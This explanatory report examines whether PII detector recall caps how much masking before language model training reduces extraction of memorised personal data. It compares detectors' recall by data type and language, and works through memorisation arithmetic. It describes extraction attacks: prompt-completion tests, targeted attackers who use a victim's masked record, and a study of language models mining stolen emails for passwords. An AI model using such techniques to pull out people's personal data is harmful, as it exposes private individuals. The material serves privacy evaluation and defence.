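# Detection Recall and the Limits of Masking Personal Data Before Language Model Training

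## What do detection recall, masking and extraction mean, and what would a ceiling be?

A language model is a program that learns to continue text by training on a very large amount of it. That text usually contains personal data, information that relates to an identifiable person. A model can store pieces of its training text and reproduce them when someone supplies the right opening words, so developers often clean the text before training. They run a detector, which is software that marks where personal data occur, and then mask the marked data by replacing each item with a placeholder or an invented value.

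A detector's recall is the share of the personal data that it finds. Recall would be a ceiling on what masking can achieve if a detector that finds 95 per cent of the personal data could prevent at most 95 per cent of the leakage. Whether this holds depends on what one counts and on what a model does with the text that the detector missed.

### One email signature, from raw text to attack

Take an invented person who ends her emails like this:

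> Ilse Varrow, harbour pilot, Skerrow
> 0555 014 772, quillback73@postmole.example

Her name, phone number and email address are direct identifiers. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (Pilán, Lison and colleagues, 2022) defines these as values unique to one individual, which can disclose an identity alone. Her job and her town are indirect identifiers, facts that single someone out only in combination. The country may have hundreds of harbour pilots and Skerrow thousands of residents, but Skerrow probably has very few harbour pilots. Researchers usually cite the combination of gender, birth date and postcode, which singles out between 63 and 87 per cent of the United States population. Direct identifiers mostly fall into a few familiar types, but indirect ones are more varied because almost any fact about a person's life can help to narrow down who they are.

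Suppose Varrow's employer trains a model on its email archive. *Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (Lukas, Salem and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual masking procedure. A tagger, which is a small trained model, labels the names, places and numbers in each sentence, and a script replaces every labelled item with the same neutral placeholder. Some developers prefer a category label or a fixed code for each person. Both keep more of the meaning, but a fixed code also lets a reader connect the sentences about one person.

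With category labels, most of Varrow's signatures read "NAME, harbour pilot, Skerrow, PHONE, EMAIL". Her job and town remain because the developer set the detector to look only for names, numbers and addresses. In one message she wrote her email address with the words "at" and "dot" in place of the symbols, and the detector missed it.

Each occurrence of an identifier is a mention. If Varrow's email address occurs 40 times in the archive, it is one identifier with 40 mentions. If the detector catches only 39 of them, the address is a missed identifier, because one mention remains in the masked archive. The model trains on that archive, and the employer puts it into service. If a stranger later types "harbour pilot, Skerrow" and the model's output contains the quillback address, the stranger has extracted it.

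### Counting what a detector finds

Suppose the archive holds 100 mentions of identifiers. The detector marks 95 of them and also marks ten ordinary words by mistake. Its recall, written r from here on, is the share of true mentions that it marks, 95 out of 100, or 0.95. Its precision is the share of marked items that are identifiers, 95 out of 105, or about 0.90. Low precision damages the text by blanking out harmless words, but it exposes nobody, so the ceiling claim is about recall alone.

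What counts as "found" depends on the unit being counted. Suppose the 100 mentions come from 25 emails written by ten people. Each person has a name, a phone number, an email address and a home address, so there are forty identifiers in total. The five misses might involve five people in five separate emails. Or they might all come from a single email that contained all four of one person's identifiers, with the name appearing twice.

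| Unit | Misses spread over five people | All misses in one email |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions marked | 95 of 100 (0.95) | 95 of 100 (0.95) |
| Identifiers with every mention marked | 35 of 40 (0.88) | 36 of 40 (0.90) |
| Emails with every mention marked | 20 of 25 (0.80) | 24 of 25 (0.96) |
| People with every mention marked | 5 of 10 (0.50) | 9 of 10 (0.90) |

So the same 95 per cent recall can leave one person exposed or half of them, depending on how the misses are spread across documents. *A unified framework for evaluating the risk of re-identification* (Scaiano, Middleton and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with 250 mentions of patients' surnames in 100 medical documents. A tool that finds 230 of them has a recall of 0.92, but if the 20 misses are in 20 different documents, its recall by document is 0.80. The gap can be far wider in practice. On a standard set of hospital records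 with invented names, the paper's tool caught 80 per cent of the mentions of direct identifiers but removed all of them from only 19 per cent of the documents.

Evaluators have not settled on a single unit. Pilán and colleagues count an identifier as protected only if the detector catches every mention in the document, since a name masked three times out of four can still be read. *LeakageBench* (2026), a test for scanned pages, treats a page as leaking if one identifier on it survives. *Morpheus* (2026), an evaluation on Greek clinical notes, reports the share of identifiers removed, the share of words removed, and the share of notes with anything left. Beskorovainyi (2026) points out in *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* that document counts also depend on length, because longer documents offer more chances for a miss and so leak more often at the same recall.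 A recall figure without its unit is therefore a poor guide to how many people remain exposed.

### How a model stores a string and gives it back

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training compares those probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make that token more likely there. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A six-token address comes out about once in a trillion attempts if the model gives each token a probability of 0.01, but more than half the time if each has a probability of 0.9.

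Most of this adjusting teaches the model general patterns of language, which help it predict many texts. But nothing in English or in the way people choose email addresses leads to the string "quillback73", so the model can get better at predicting it only by storing it. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports that, in a training set without duplicates, the model memorised texts more when they had more rare words, which fits this explanation.

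A model has memorised a training string if it gives that string an unusually high probability after some prompt. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) uses "extraction" more narrowly, for strings that a prompt brings out, and notes that a model can memorise a string that no prompt reliably recovers. The common test splits a training passage in two, gives the model the first part and checks whether it writes the second. Each part is usually fifty tokens, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026).

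Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, ran such a test on 483 email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses that they had checked by hand in the Pile, a public training collection. They gave Pythia-6.9B, an open model trained on the Pile, up to eighty of the tokens before each one. The model completed 13.6 per cent of the addresses and numbers exactly, including nearly 20 per cent of the email addresses and about 3 per cent of the ordinary phone numbers.

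Some of those completions may be good guesses. If Varrow's address were ilse.varrow@postmole.example, a model that had never seen it could have built it from her name and her employer's domain, so the invented address has nothing to do with her name. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, examined recoveries in 32 languages and found that nearly all of them came from prompts that already contained much of the answer. When they excluded such prompts, the success rate fell almost to zero, and they conclude that earlier studies overstated memorisation. The 13.6 per cent figure is open to this objection because it counts every exact completion, including guessable ones.

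Cooper and colleagues propose testing the model on comparable strings it never saw and attributing to memorisation only the reproduction above that baseline. The baseline can be large. On ten-token endings of Wikipedia passages, one model reproduced unseen text about 24 per cent as often as its training text.

The prompt doesn't need to contain the victim's name, either. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) distinguishes attackers who want any personal data from attackers who target a particular person. The best-informed attacker in the study has the target's training record with the identifiers removed. For Varrow, that record would be the masked email, whose remaining words are exactly the ones that came before her address in training.

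### The ceiling as an argument

To say how much masking helps, one needs a before and an after. Fix a list of identifiers from the raw text and an attack with a set query budget, the number of attempts allowed per target. The extraction rate is the share of the list that the attack recovers. (Lukas and colleagues call this the attacker's "recall", which has nothing to do with r.) Now train one model on the raw text and another on the masked text, and run the same attack on both:

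leakage reduction = 1 − (extraction rate with masking ÷ extraction rate without masking)

Suppose the list has 1,000 identifiers. If the attack recovers 100 from the first model and five from the second, the rates are 10 per cent and 0.5 per cent, and the leakage reduction is 0.95.

The ceiling claim then runs as follows:

1. A model cannot memorise a string that is absent from its training text.
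2. Masking takes the share r of the mentions out of the training text.
3. The remaining share, 1 − r, stays in, and the model can memorise it.
4. Therefore masking cannot reduce leakage by more than r.

Step 1 is close to a definition. Cooper and colleagues state it explicitly, but they count a model as having seen a string if it has seen a near-copy. A model that has seen Varrow's spelled-out address could therefore still produce the ordinary one.

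Versions of this argument are common. Beskorovainyi writes that "the safeguard is only as good as its recall", though about documents that people send to a chatbot, not training text. *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (2025) lists the tagger's misses as a limitation of every scheme that relies on one. It adds that these misses also distort the measurement of leaks, because a leaked identifier isn't counted if the tagger never listed it. *Anonymous-by-Construction* (2026) presents an optimistic version of the same idea and claims that high recall leaves text "effectively free of personal information". Lukas and colleagues call it a "false assumption" that scrubbing is enough.

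Scaiano and colleagues expressed the premises as probabilities: the chance of a leak is 1 − r, a detected identifier carries no risk, and a leaked one identifies the patient with certainty. They acknowledge that the last premise overstates the danger. Assuming certainty is a reasonable precaution for a document that people will read, because anyone who opens the file can see a missed name. The assumption doesn't fit training text, where a model has to memorize the missed name and then reproduce it before it harms anyone.

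This affects step 3, which says only that the model *can* memorise what the detector missed. That is too weak to support step 4. Let e be the extraction rate for the whole list without masking, and q the rate for the missed identifiers in the model trained on masked text. If each identifier has a single mention and the caught ones are out of reach, then

leakage reduction = 1 − (1 − r) × q ÷ e

Suppose r is 0.95, e is 10 per cent and the list has 1,000 identifiers. Without masking, the attack recovers 100 of them. With masking, only the 50 that the detector misses remain in the training data. If those leak at 10 per cent, the attack recovers five, and the leakage reduction is 0.95, equal to r. If they leak at 20 per cent, it recovers ten, and the reduction is 0.90. If they leak at 2 per cent, it recovers one, and the reduction is 0.99.

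So the reduction is at most r, making recall a ceiling, when the missed identifiers leak at least as readily as the list did before masking. The reduction is at least r, making recall a floor, when they leak no more readily than the list did. It equals r when the two rates match. People who quote recall as "the protection" usually mean equality, and people who warn about misses usually mean a ceiling. Both claims depend on q, which detector scores don't measure.

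### What the argument takes for granted

The arithmetic above treats each mention in isolation, but Varrow's address was mentioned forty times. If the detector catches 39 of those mentions, recall by mention is 0.975, yet the address is still in the training text, though only once. Lukas and colleagues found that identifiers occurring twice as often in their training data also leaked about twice as often, so masking the other 39 mentions may still make the address less likely to leak. Repetition can therefore make the result higher or lower than r.

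Leakage also depends on which identifiers the detector misses. Suppose a list contains 500 email addresses and 500 phone numbers, and the attack recovers 20 per cent of the addresses and 3 per cent of the numbers, which are rounded versions of the rates Subramani and colleagues measured. Without masking, the attack recovers 115 identifiers. A detector with r = 0.95 misses fifty. If all fifty are phone numbers, the attack should recover one or two, and the leakage reduction is about 0.99. If all fifty are email addresses, it should recover ten, and the reduction is about 0.91. On these figures, it is a poor assumption that all identifiers are equally extractable.

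A further assumption is that masking one person's data does not change anyone else's risk. If it does, q can change even when the missed text stays the same. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) report that removing some people's addresses from the training data can make a model output other people's.

Finally, r is a share of only the identifiers that the evaluators chose to look for. Pilán and colleagues tested Presidio, a widely used detector, on court judgments and found that it missed every case number. Presidio had no category for case numbers, although anyone can use one to look up the applicant. The test revealed the failure because the annotators had marked case numbers as identifiers. If the answer key had followed Presidio's own categories, the omission would not have lowered its score. Even with a broad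 key, personal information can still be inferred from context. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a masking system that caught 99.7 per cent of the direct identifiers in a set of judgments, while another model could still infer about two thirds of the personal information. A detector that marked every name, number and address in the employer's archive would score r = 1, but "harbour pilot, Skerrow" would remain at the foot of every email that Varrow sent.

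## How much personal data do detectors find?

In most tests, detectors find nearly every email address but miss many home addresses. Software can recognise email addresses by their form alone because they look much the same everywhere. Names and home addresses have no fixed form, so detectors have to rely on the surrounding words, which leads to errors more often, especially in unfamiliar kinds of text.

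### Hand-written rules

The simplest detectors are lists of rules. A rule for email addresses describes their form with a regular expression, a notation for text patterns: letters or digits, an @ sign, more letters, a dot and an ending. Form alone doesn't identify a payment card number, because an order number can also have sixteen digits, but card numbers contain a checksum. To check it, the detector doubles every second digit, starting with the second from the right, subtracts nine from any result above nine, and adds the results to the remaining digits. In a valid card number the total is a multiple of ten. The test number 4111 1111 1111 1111 comes to 30. Only one in ten random numbers passes, so the check removes about nine in ten of the detector's false alarms.

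A rule can also require a keyword nearby. For American bank routing numbers, Microsoft's *Sensitive information types in Exchange Server* describes a rule that accepts nine digits in the right format if a phrase such as "aba routing" appears within 300 characters.

These conditions raise precision but lower recall. A card number with a typing error fails the checksum, the last four digits alone don't fit the pattern, and a routing number in a long table may be too far from its heading. In *PIIBench* (2026), a test set merged from ten public ones, Presidio found none of the 23 card numbers, although it has a rule for them. This could be because the numbers were invented, since nine in ten invented numbers would fail the checksum. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) describes a detector from the network company Cisco that ignores checksums and marks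 any value the text presents as a card number.

Rules fail completely on names. *Hardening x402* (2026) tested rules on the short messages that accompany payments by AI agents. Its regular expressions found almost all the email addresses, bank account numbers, card numbers and social security numbers, but no names, because no pattern can list all the names people have. In the archive of Ilse Varrow's employer, a rule of this kind would catch "quillback73@postmole.example" every time, but it would miss the spelled-out copy and the name "Ilse Varrow".

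### Trained taggers

A tagger learns from text in which someone has already marked the identifiers. It uses the neighbouring words to estimate how likely each token is to begin, continue or end an identifier. For example, a name is likely after "medical records for". On the same payment messages, a standard tagger from the spaCy software library found 55 per cent of the names. It did much better in free-text descriptions than in web addresses and labelled fields, which have hardly any grammar and so provide fewer contextual clues.

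Several detectors released in 2026 are taggers built from pretrained language models. One of them, Privacy Filter, began as a small text-generating model, according to its model card (OpenAI, 2026). The developers replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that assigns each token to one of 33 classes. There are four position labels for each of eight types of data, plus a class for ordinary text. The developers also let the model read the words on both sides of a token. A final step picks the most plausible sequence of labels and rules out invalid ones, such as a name that ends before it starts. OpenAI uses a fine-tuned version in its own privacy work.

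Privacy Filter still depends on nearby context to identify personal data. OpenAI wrote texts in which someone says early on that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number and gives the number much later. Recall fell as the distance between the two grew.

Developers often combine the methods. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) describes a detector that uses rules for email addresses, bank cards and several Russian official numbers, and a tagger for the rest. In the developers' own test, the rules scored between 95 and 100 per cent on F1, a measure that combines recall with precision. On a public set of medical and legal questions, the tagger did best on emails, phone numbers and addresses, but a model trained for that task beat it on names and usernames.

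### Language models as detectors

A developer can also give a document to a general language model, ask it to list all the personal data, and then search the document for each item on the list. If the model overlooks an item or copies it inexactly, the search won't find it and the item stays in the text.

Language models have the advantage of being able to handle unusual cases. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) searched half a million emails from the energy company Enron to see what a criminal could extract from a stolen mailbox. Google's Sensitive Data Protection, a conventional commercial tool, found slightly more than 300 passwords, with a precision just under 70 per cent. A language model found over 600, with a precision above 95 per cent. Recall can't be calculated for either because nobody knows how many passwords the emails contain.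 But if nearly all the language model's finds are real, Google's tool caught at most about half of the passwords. Passwords have no fixed form, so recognising one in a phrase like "use bluebird until Friday" requires understanding the sentence. Searching the whole collection cost $60 to $100 with the language model and $1.50 with Google's tool.

*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compared five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records covering 51 types of data in 25 languages. Presidio found 23 per cent of the mentions that gave an identifier in full. For partial mentions, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a number, it found 2 per cent, while GPT-4.1 found 78 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84 per cent. Presidio scored lower partly because it was not built to recognise some of the data types. The benchmark also has a category for "obfuscated" mentions, which includes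 placeholders such as "[NAME]" that expose nobody if a detector misses them.

A small language model can find less than Presidio, however. In *An Agentic Workflow for Detecting Personally Identifiable Information in Crash Narratives* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B found 58 per cent of the names in written accounts of road crashes, while Presidio found 68 per cent. The larger models in these comparisons now have successors, so their results probably understate what a language model can find today.

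### What data platforms and open corpora mask

Presidio, which Microsoft developed and an open-source project now maintains, combines rules with a tagger. Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio* lists the detection method for each type of data. Presidio detects card numbers by pattern and checksum, American passport numbers by pattern and context, and names and places by "custom logic", which in the default setup is mostly the spaCy tagger. The entry for places covers cities, provinces, countries and mountains but doesn't mention street addresses, and the list has no entry for job titles. Presidio's documentation warns that there is "no guarantee" it will find everything, and Microsoft's *Evaluating PII detection with Presidio* advises users to test it on their own data.

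Platforms that scan databases can also miss personal data when it fills only part of a column. Microsoft's Purview, a catalogue for company data, gives a column one of its built-in labels only if at least 60 per cent of the values match, and customers cannot change that threshold. If half the entries in a comments column are phone numbers, the column gets no phone label.

Google's tool did poorly on Enron passwords, but passwords are hard to detect, so that result is weak evidence of how well it finds phone numbers. Private AI's *How to Properly Benchmark PII Detection Solutions* compares the company's own detector with others, including Amazon's equivalent of the Google tool, a text-analysis service called Comprehend. The test uses about 45,000 words of English that annotators checked at least three times. This is a vendor benchmark, and it scores only the types of personal data that both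 products in a comparison cover, so it doesn't penalize a product for types it doesn't cover.

The builders of open training corpora mostly attempt much less than these tools allow. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), *The German Commons* (2025) and *Common Corpus* (2025) describe large collections of openly licensed text. *Apertus* (2025) and *From Data to Device* (2026) describe language models together with the preparation of their training data. Each has a short list of types to mask:

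| Source | Types masked | Method |
|---|---|---|
| *The Common Pile v0.1* | Email, phone, IP address | Regular expressions |
| *Apertus* | Email, IP address, bank account (IBAN) | Regular expressions |
| *From Data to Device* | Email, phone, IBAN, payment card | Regular expressions, with Presidio |
| *Common Corpus* | Email, phone, IP address, IBAN, web address | Presidio with added patterns |
| *The German Commons* | Email, phone, IP address, IBAN, payment card, web address | Regular expressions and Presidio |

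None of these lists includes names or home addresses. After any of these procedures, Varrow's signature would still contain her name, job and town, and the Apertus procedure would also leave her phone number. There are practical reasons for these omissions. Regular expressions are fast, and the Apertus developers, who call their masking "best-effort", had hundreds of terabytes to process.

Some developers rely on dataset publishers to mask personal data. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on about 8.2 trillion tokens. Its developers mask email addresses and numbers in the text they collect themselves but use public datasets unchanged, reasoning that the publishers "already apply their own PII handling". *EngGPT2* (2026) also leaves the handling of personal data to the creators of the datasets it uses. Recall on these datasets therefore depends on the detectors their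 publishers used.

### Recall by type

Furukawa and Oprea measured Presidio on their invented medical and legal conversations, where they knew every identifier because they had inserted it. The crash study measured Presidio on real accounts of accidents. In a vendor benchmark, OpenAI tested its Privacy Filter on short English sentences, once with a clue just before the value ("This is my home landline number:") and once with the value alone.

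| Type | Presidio, invented conversations | Presidio, crash accounts | Privacy Filter, clue first | Privacy Filter, no clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Phone numbers | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| Names | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Places or addresses | 0.62 | – | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Dates | 1.00 | – | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| Account numbers and other codes | – | 0.39 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

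Email addresses are the only type with nearly complete recall in every column. Presidio's recall on dates was perfect, but it also marked medication quantities and postcodes as dates, and only 13 per cent of what it marked as dates was right. For places, Furukawa and Oprea observed Presidio missing street addresses and postcodes or labelling them as people's names. An average can hide these failures. Presidio's overall recall on the crash accounts was 0.93, although it found only 39 per cent of the alphanumeric codes.

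Furukawa and Oprea count an identifier as found if Presidio masked it under any label. If the label also has to be right, recall for phone numbers falls from 0.99 to 0.78. This makes no difference to a developer who masks everything Presidio detects. But a developer who masks only phone numbers and email addresses, which is close to how several of the corpora above were masked, could leave in about a fifth of the phone numbers because Presidio mislabeled them.

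Recall also depends on how many false alarms a developer will accept. Hsu and Berlin adjusted each detector so that it wrongly flagged any given type of personal data in at most one in a thousand real chatbot conversations. At that setting, they tested the detectors on AI4Privacy, a synthetic test set, using their own labels. Other companies' detectors recognised 98 to 99 per cent of texts with an email address, 81 to 95 per cent with a phone number and 57 to 69 per cent with a card number. Cisco's detector reached 98 per cent on card numbers. This is another vendor benchmark, and Cisco's detector was trained on labels written to the same definitions as the test labels.

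### Why measured recall is usually too high

Researchers have often not measured recall on large web corpora. In an early audit, *Detecting personal information in training corpora* (2023), Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues had annotators check what the detectors had marked, which measures precision. Their rule-based detector marked about 1.28 million ordinary phone numbers in the Pile, of which they expect some 278,000 to be real. We can't tell from this how many phone numbers it missed, because the annotators never looked at unmarked text.

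The court judgments of Pilán and colleagues show what detectors miss, because annotators read every judgment in full, but the judgments are all in English and of one kind. Later benchmarks cover more languages and topics, but most of them use invented text.

Personal data tends to be easy to detect in invented text. Furukawa and Oprea's phone numbers all have the same American format, and Presidio found 99 per cent of them. In tests for Common Corpus on real multilingual documents, Presidio's standard settings recognised only 55 to 60 per cent of the texts that contained phone numbers, because people write phone numbers in so many ways. Additional patterns raised this to 85 per cent. The first study counted phone numbers and the second counted texts, but that hardly explains a gap of about forty points.

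A new subject can also lower recall. OpenAI's headline recall for Privacy Filter is 0.98, on a synthetic multilingual benchmark in a style familiar to the model. On synthetic medical and legal questions, OpenAI measured 0.795, partly because these contain unfamiliar kinds of account number. *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026) reports tests on 32 datasets from outside the company. Recall was 0.85 on AI4Privacy, 0.70 on another general set and 0.49 on English financial documents, where the model missed details such as employers' names in running text. Uppala's scoring is stricter than the method behind OpenAI's main figure, which counts tokens, so that finding three of the four tokens in a name earns three quarters of the credit. Uppala gave credit only when the detected text matched the whole identifier exactly. Neither method is quite right for judging masking, since half a surname may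 or may not be enough to identify someone.

*Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) reports a recall of 0.627 for Privacy Filter on 100 synthetic texts. Non-English addresses were the largest group of misses. The sample is small and built from seven templates, but other tests also show lower recall in languages that were less common in the detectors' training data. In OpenAI's own multilingual test, recall ranged from 0.93 for Portuguese to 0.80 for Hausa.

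For some languages the outside results are far worse. Uppala tested Privacy Filter on people's names in news and encyclopedia text and found F1 scores of 0.40 in English, 0.04 in Persian and 0.03 in Ukrainian. OpenAI designed Privacy Filter to mark only private people, and encyclopedias are mostly about public ones, so some of the misses are probably intended. That cannot explain why English scored ten times as high as Persian or Ukrainian on the same kind of text. OpenAI measured a recall of 0.89 for Russian, which shares a script with Ukrainian, and 0.86 for Arabic, which shares one with Persian, but it used invented sentences with many types of data besides names. Its figure for Russian is therefore not a reliable guide to how well Privacy Filter would mask Ukrainian text.

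Annotators also disagree about what counts as personal data, and this can change measured recall more than switching detectors does. Hsu and Berlin gave a language model a detailed written definition of each type and had it relabel two benchmarks. The original AI4Privacy labels mark "YV9022888" in the sentence "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number, but it doesn't meet the new definition because nothing in the sentence indicates a passport. Cisco's detector recognised 92 per cent of the texts with social security numbers when scored against the new labels and 24 per cent when scored against the old ones, with the same output both times.

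Neither set of labels is fully correct. When Hsu and Berlin used two other language models to check a sample of the cases their definitions had removed, the models' judgements matched the new labels about 70 per cent of the time. Some of the rest were real formats that the definitions missed, such as a Swiss social security number without the words "social security" near it. A developer who wants to keep identifiers out of a language model would probably prefer the older, broader labels here, and so the lower recall measured against them.

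Answer keys also contain mistakes. OpenAI reviewed the spans that Privacy Filter had marked but its main benchmark had not, and found about 10,000 real identifiers missing from the key. Because the review covered only those spans, identifiers missed by both the key and the model still count as ordinary text, which makes recall look better than it is. Vats and colleagues had people reread 25 of their records in full, and estimated that their key lacks fewer than 3.3 per cent of the identifiers. That check is good by the standards of the field, but the estimate is too coarse to confirm that a detector misses only 1 per cent.

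### Why misses come in groups

Most misses have a cause, and the cause usually affects many mentions at once. A detector with a recall of 0.95 can therefore miss the same identifier many times, which would rarely happen if misses were independent.

Format is one such cause. In a benchmark released by NVIDIA, annotators had labelled web addresses such as "http://192.168.1.100:8080/…" but not the IP addresses inside them. NVIDIA trained a detector on the benchmark's training data, and the detector seems to have learned to ignore these IP addresses too. It recognised 99.5 per cent of the texts with IP addresses by the original labels, but only 72 per cent after Hsu and Berlin labelled the embedded ones. The original test couldn't reveal the problem because its labels omitted the same addresses. A server log might contain thousands of embedded IP addresses, and this detector would miss most of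 them.

Recall also varies by language. Hsu and Berlin tested four kinds of official and card numbers in AI4Privacy, using only texts where the old and new labels agreed. A detector from the company Fastino recognised the numbers in 53 to 78 per cent of these texts in six European languages, but in only 28 per cent in Hindi and 26 per cent in Telugu. If a corpus is mostly English with a little Telugu, overall recall will be close to English recall even though most of the Telugu speakers' numbers remain unmasked.

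Detectors tend to miss an unusual name repeatedly, which concentrates the misses on one person. OpenAI lists uncommon names, regional naming customs and initials among the things Privacy Filter is likely to miss. A tagger that doesn't recognise "Varrow" as a surname will tend to miss it in every signature, because the surrounding words are the same each time. Models memorise repeated text more readily, so forty misses of one person's name may be worse for that person than one miss each would be for forty people.

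Finally, when developers reuse a dataset without masking it again, personal data that the original masking missed can end up in the training text of every model they build from it. A.X K2 and EngGPT2 both draw on the public web collection FineWeb2, and neither project masks it again, so an email address missed by the original masking can end up in the training text of both models.

### What a clean sample can show

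The best way to measure recall on a particular corpus is to draw a random sample of the text, have people mark every identifier by hand, and check which ones the detector found. Suppose they mark 300 mentions and the detector found them all.

A detector that finds all 300 mentions of personal data in a test sample may still miss some in the full corpus. If it missed 1 per cent of all mentions, the chance of finding 300 in a row would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the developer can rule out a miss rate above 1 per cent, but not a lower one. In a corpus with ten million mentions, a 1 per cent miss rate would leave 100,000 in the text.

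If a detector finds all n mentions in a sample, the developer can rule out miss rates above roughly 3 divided by n. Lowering that limit from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent requires 3,000 mentions without a miss, and even then 10,000 missed mentions could remain in the corpus. Most text contains no identifiers, so people would have to read a lot of it to find 3,000 mentions. If there is one mention in every 500 words, they would have to read 1.5 million words carefully.

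The calculation also assumes that each mention is a separate test of the detector, which is not true when misses are grouped. Suppose the 300 mentions come from 30 documents with ten in each, and the detector tends to find either all or none of the mentions in a document, depending on the document's language or layout. The sample is then closer to 30 tests than to 300. Finding every mention in 30 such documents rules out only miss rates above roughly 10 per cent, and a 10 per cent miss rate in the same corpus would leave a million mentions undetected.

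## If one mention in twenty is missed, how much stays extractable?

A detector with a recall of 0.95 misses one mention in twenty. If every identifier occurred only once, 5 per cent of them would stay in the training text. A repeated identifier is more likely to have at least one mention survive, but masking also leaves fewer copies of it for the model to learn from. Which effect matters more depends on how fast memorisation grows with each extra copy.

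### The arithmetic of partial masking

Let f(k) be the chance that an attack extracts an identifier with k mentions in the training text. Ignoring lucky guesses, an identifier with no mentions left cannot leak, so f(0) is zero. Masking leaves X of the k mentions in the text, where X is partly a matter of chance. Then

remaining share of leakage = E[f(X)] ÷ f(k)

where E[f(X)] is the average of f(X) over the possible values of X. The leakage reduction is one minus this share.

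The simplest assumption is that the detector misses each mention independently, with probability 1 − r. The number of missed mentions, X, then follows a binomial distribution. For r = 0.95 and k = 20, the detector misses one mention on average. It catches all twenty in 36 per cent of cases (0.95 to the power of 20), misses one in 38 per cent, misses two in 19 per cent, and misses three or more in the rest.

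The detector has removed 95 per cent of the mentions, but 64 per cent of the identifiers with twenty mentions each are still somewhere in the text. Ilse Varrow's email address, which has 40 mentions, has an 87 per cent chance of surviving. The detector would need a recall of about 0.997 to reduce the chance of survival to 5 per cent for an identifier with twenty mentions.

Personal data that survives masking does not necessarily leak, because most surviving items have only one or two copies left. How much this reduces leakage depends on the curve f. The three curves below are illustrative, not measured.

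On a linear curve, every copy adds the same amount to the chance of extraction. One copy in twenty survives on average, so 5 per cent of the leakage remains. On a logarithmic curve, with f(k) proportional to log(1 + k), the first few copies add the most. An identifier with one copy left is 23 per cent as extractable as one with twenty, and about 19 per cent of the leakage remains. On a threshold curve, an attack succeeds only if the training text holds at least five copies. Five or more of the twenty survive in about one case in 400, so about 0.3 per cent of the leakage remains.

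The weakest assumption here is that misses are independent, since detectors tend to miss the same identifier repeatedly. At the opposite extreme, a detector misses either all of an identifier's mentions or none. With a recall of 0.95, every mention of one identifier in twenty then stays in the data and all other identifiers are fully masked, so 5 per cent of the leakage remains, however leakage varies with the number of copies.

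Real detectors probably fall somewhere between. A tagger may recognise an unusual surname in some sentences but not in others. Suppose it finds every mention of nine identifiers in ten, but only half the mentions of the tenth. Its recall is still 0.95, and the remaining leakage is in the middle column:

| Curve | Independent misses | Half the mentions of one identifier in ten | All the mentions of one identifier in twenty |
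|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Logarithmic | 19% | 8% | 5% |
| Five copies needed | 0.3% | 10% | 5% |

The half-masked identifiers keep about ten copies each, more than enough if an attack needs five. On the threshold curve, they leave nearly forty times as much leakage as independent misses at the same recall.

For identifiers with equal numbers of mentions, most of the table follows from how much each extra copy adds to the chance of extraction. If each copy adds less than the one before, as on the logarithmic curve, an identifier that keeps a twentieth of its copies keeps at least a twentieth of its extractability. A share 1 − r of the copies survives on average, where r is recall by mention, so at least that share of the leakage remains and masking reduces leakage by at most r. If each copy adds more than the one before, masking reduces leakage by at least r, and on a straight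 line the reduction equals r. These results hold however the misses are grouped. The threshold curve is flat except for one jump, so it fits none of these cases, and its results fall on both sides of 5 per cent.

### How memorisation grows with repetition

Experiments have found different relationships between repetition and extraction, partly because researchers measured different things. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) let models with between 117 million and 1.5 billion parameters write freely, and counted how often they reproduced 100-character strings from their training text. A string with ten copies appeared about 1,000 times as often as a string with one. If every tenfold increase in copies had the same effect, frequency would grow with the cube of the number of copies. In the twenty-mention example with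 independent misses, masking would then leave only about 0.06 per cent of the original output, far less than the 5 per cent suggested by a recall of 0.95.

An attacker needs to see an address only once, so the risk depends on the chance that it comes out at least once in the attempts available, rather than on how often the model outputs it. Suppose a model outputs an address once in a million attempts if the training text contained one copy, and that this rate grows with the cube of the number of copies. If the attacker has 1,000 attempts, masking leaves about 0.5 per cent of the leakage. If the attacker has a million, about half remains with the same model and detector, because an address with one surviving copy has a 63 per cent chance of coming out and an address with two is almost certain to.

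The attacker also has to recognise a genuine address among invented ones, which is harder for strings that are rare in the training data. Kandpal and colleagues tested three statistical methods of telling reproduced training text from text the model invented. All three performed close to guessing on strings that appeared only once. At a false alarm rate of one in a thousand, the best method recognised up to 60 per cent of the heavily repeated strings but only 10 per cent of those that appeared once.

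The usual completion test is a stronger attack. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) ran it on passages from the Pile that had from two to about 900 copies, using prompts of up to 450 tokens. Each doubling of the number of copies raised the share of passages that the models completed by about the same number of percentage points. Completions were rare but did occur for passages with only a few copies.

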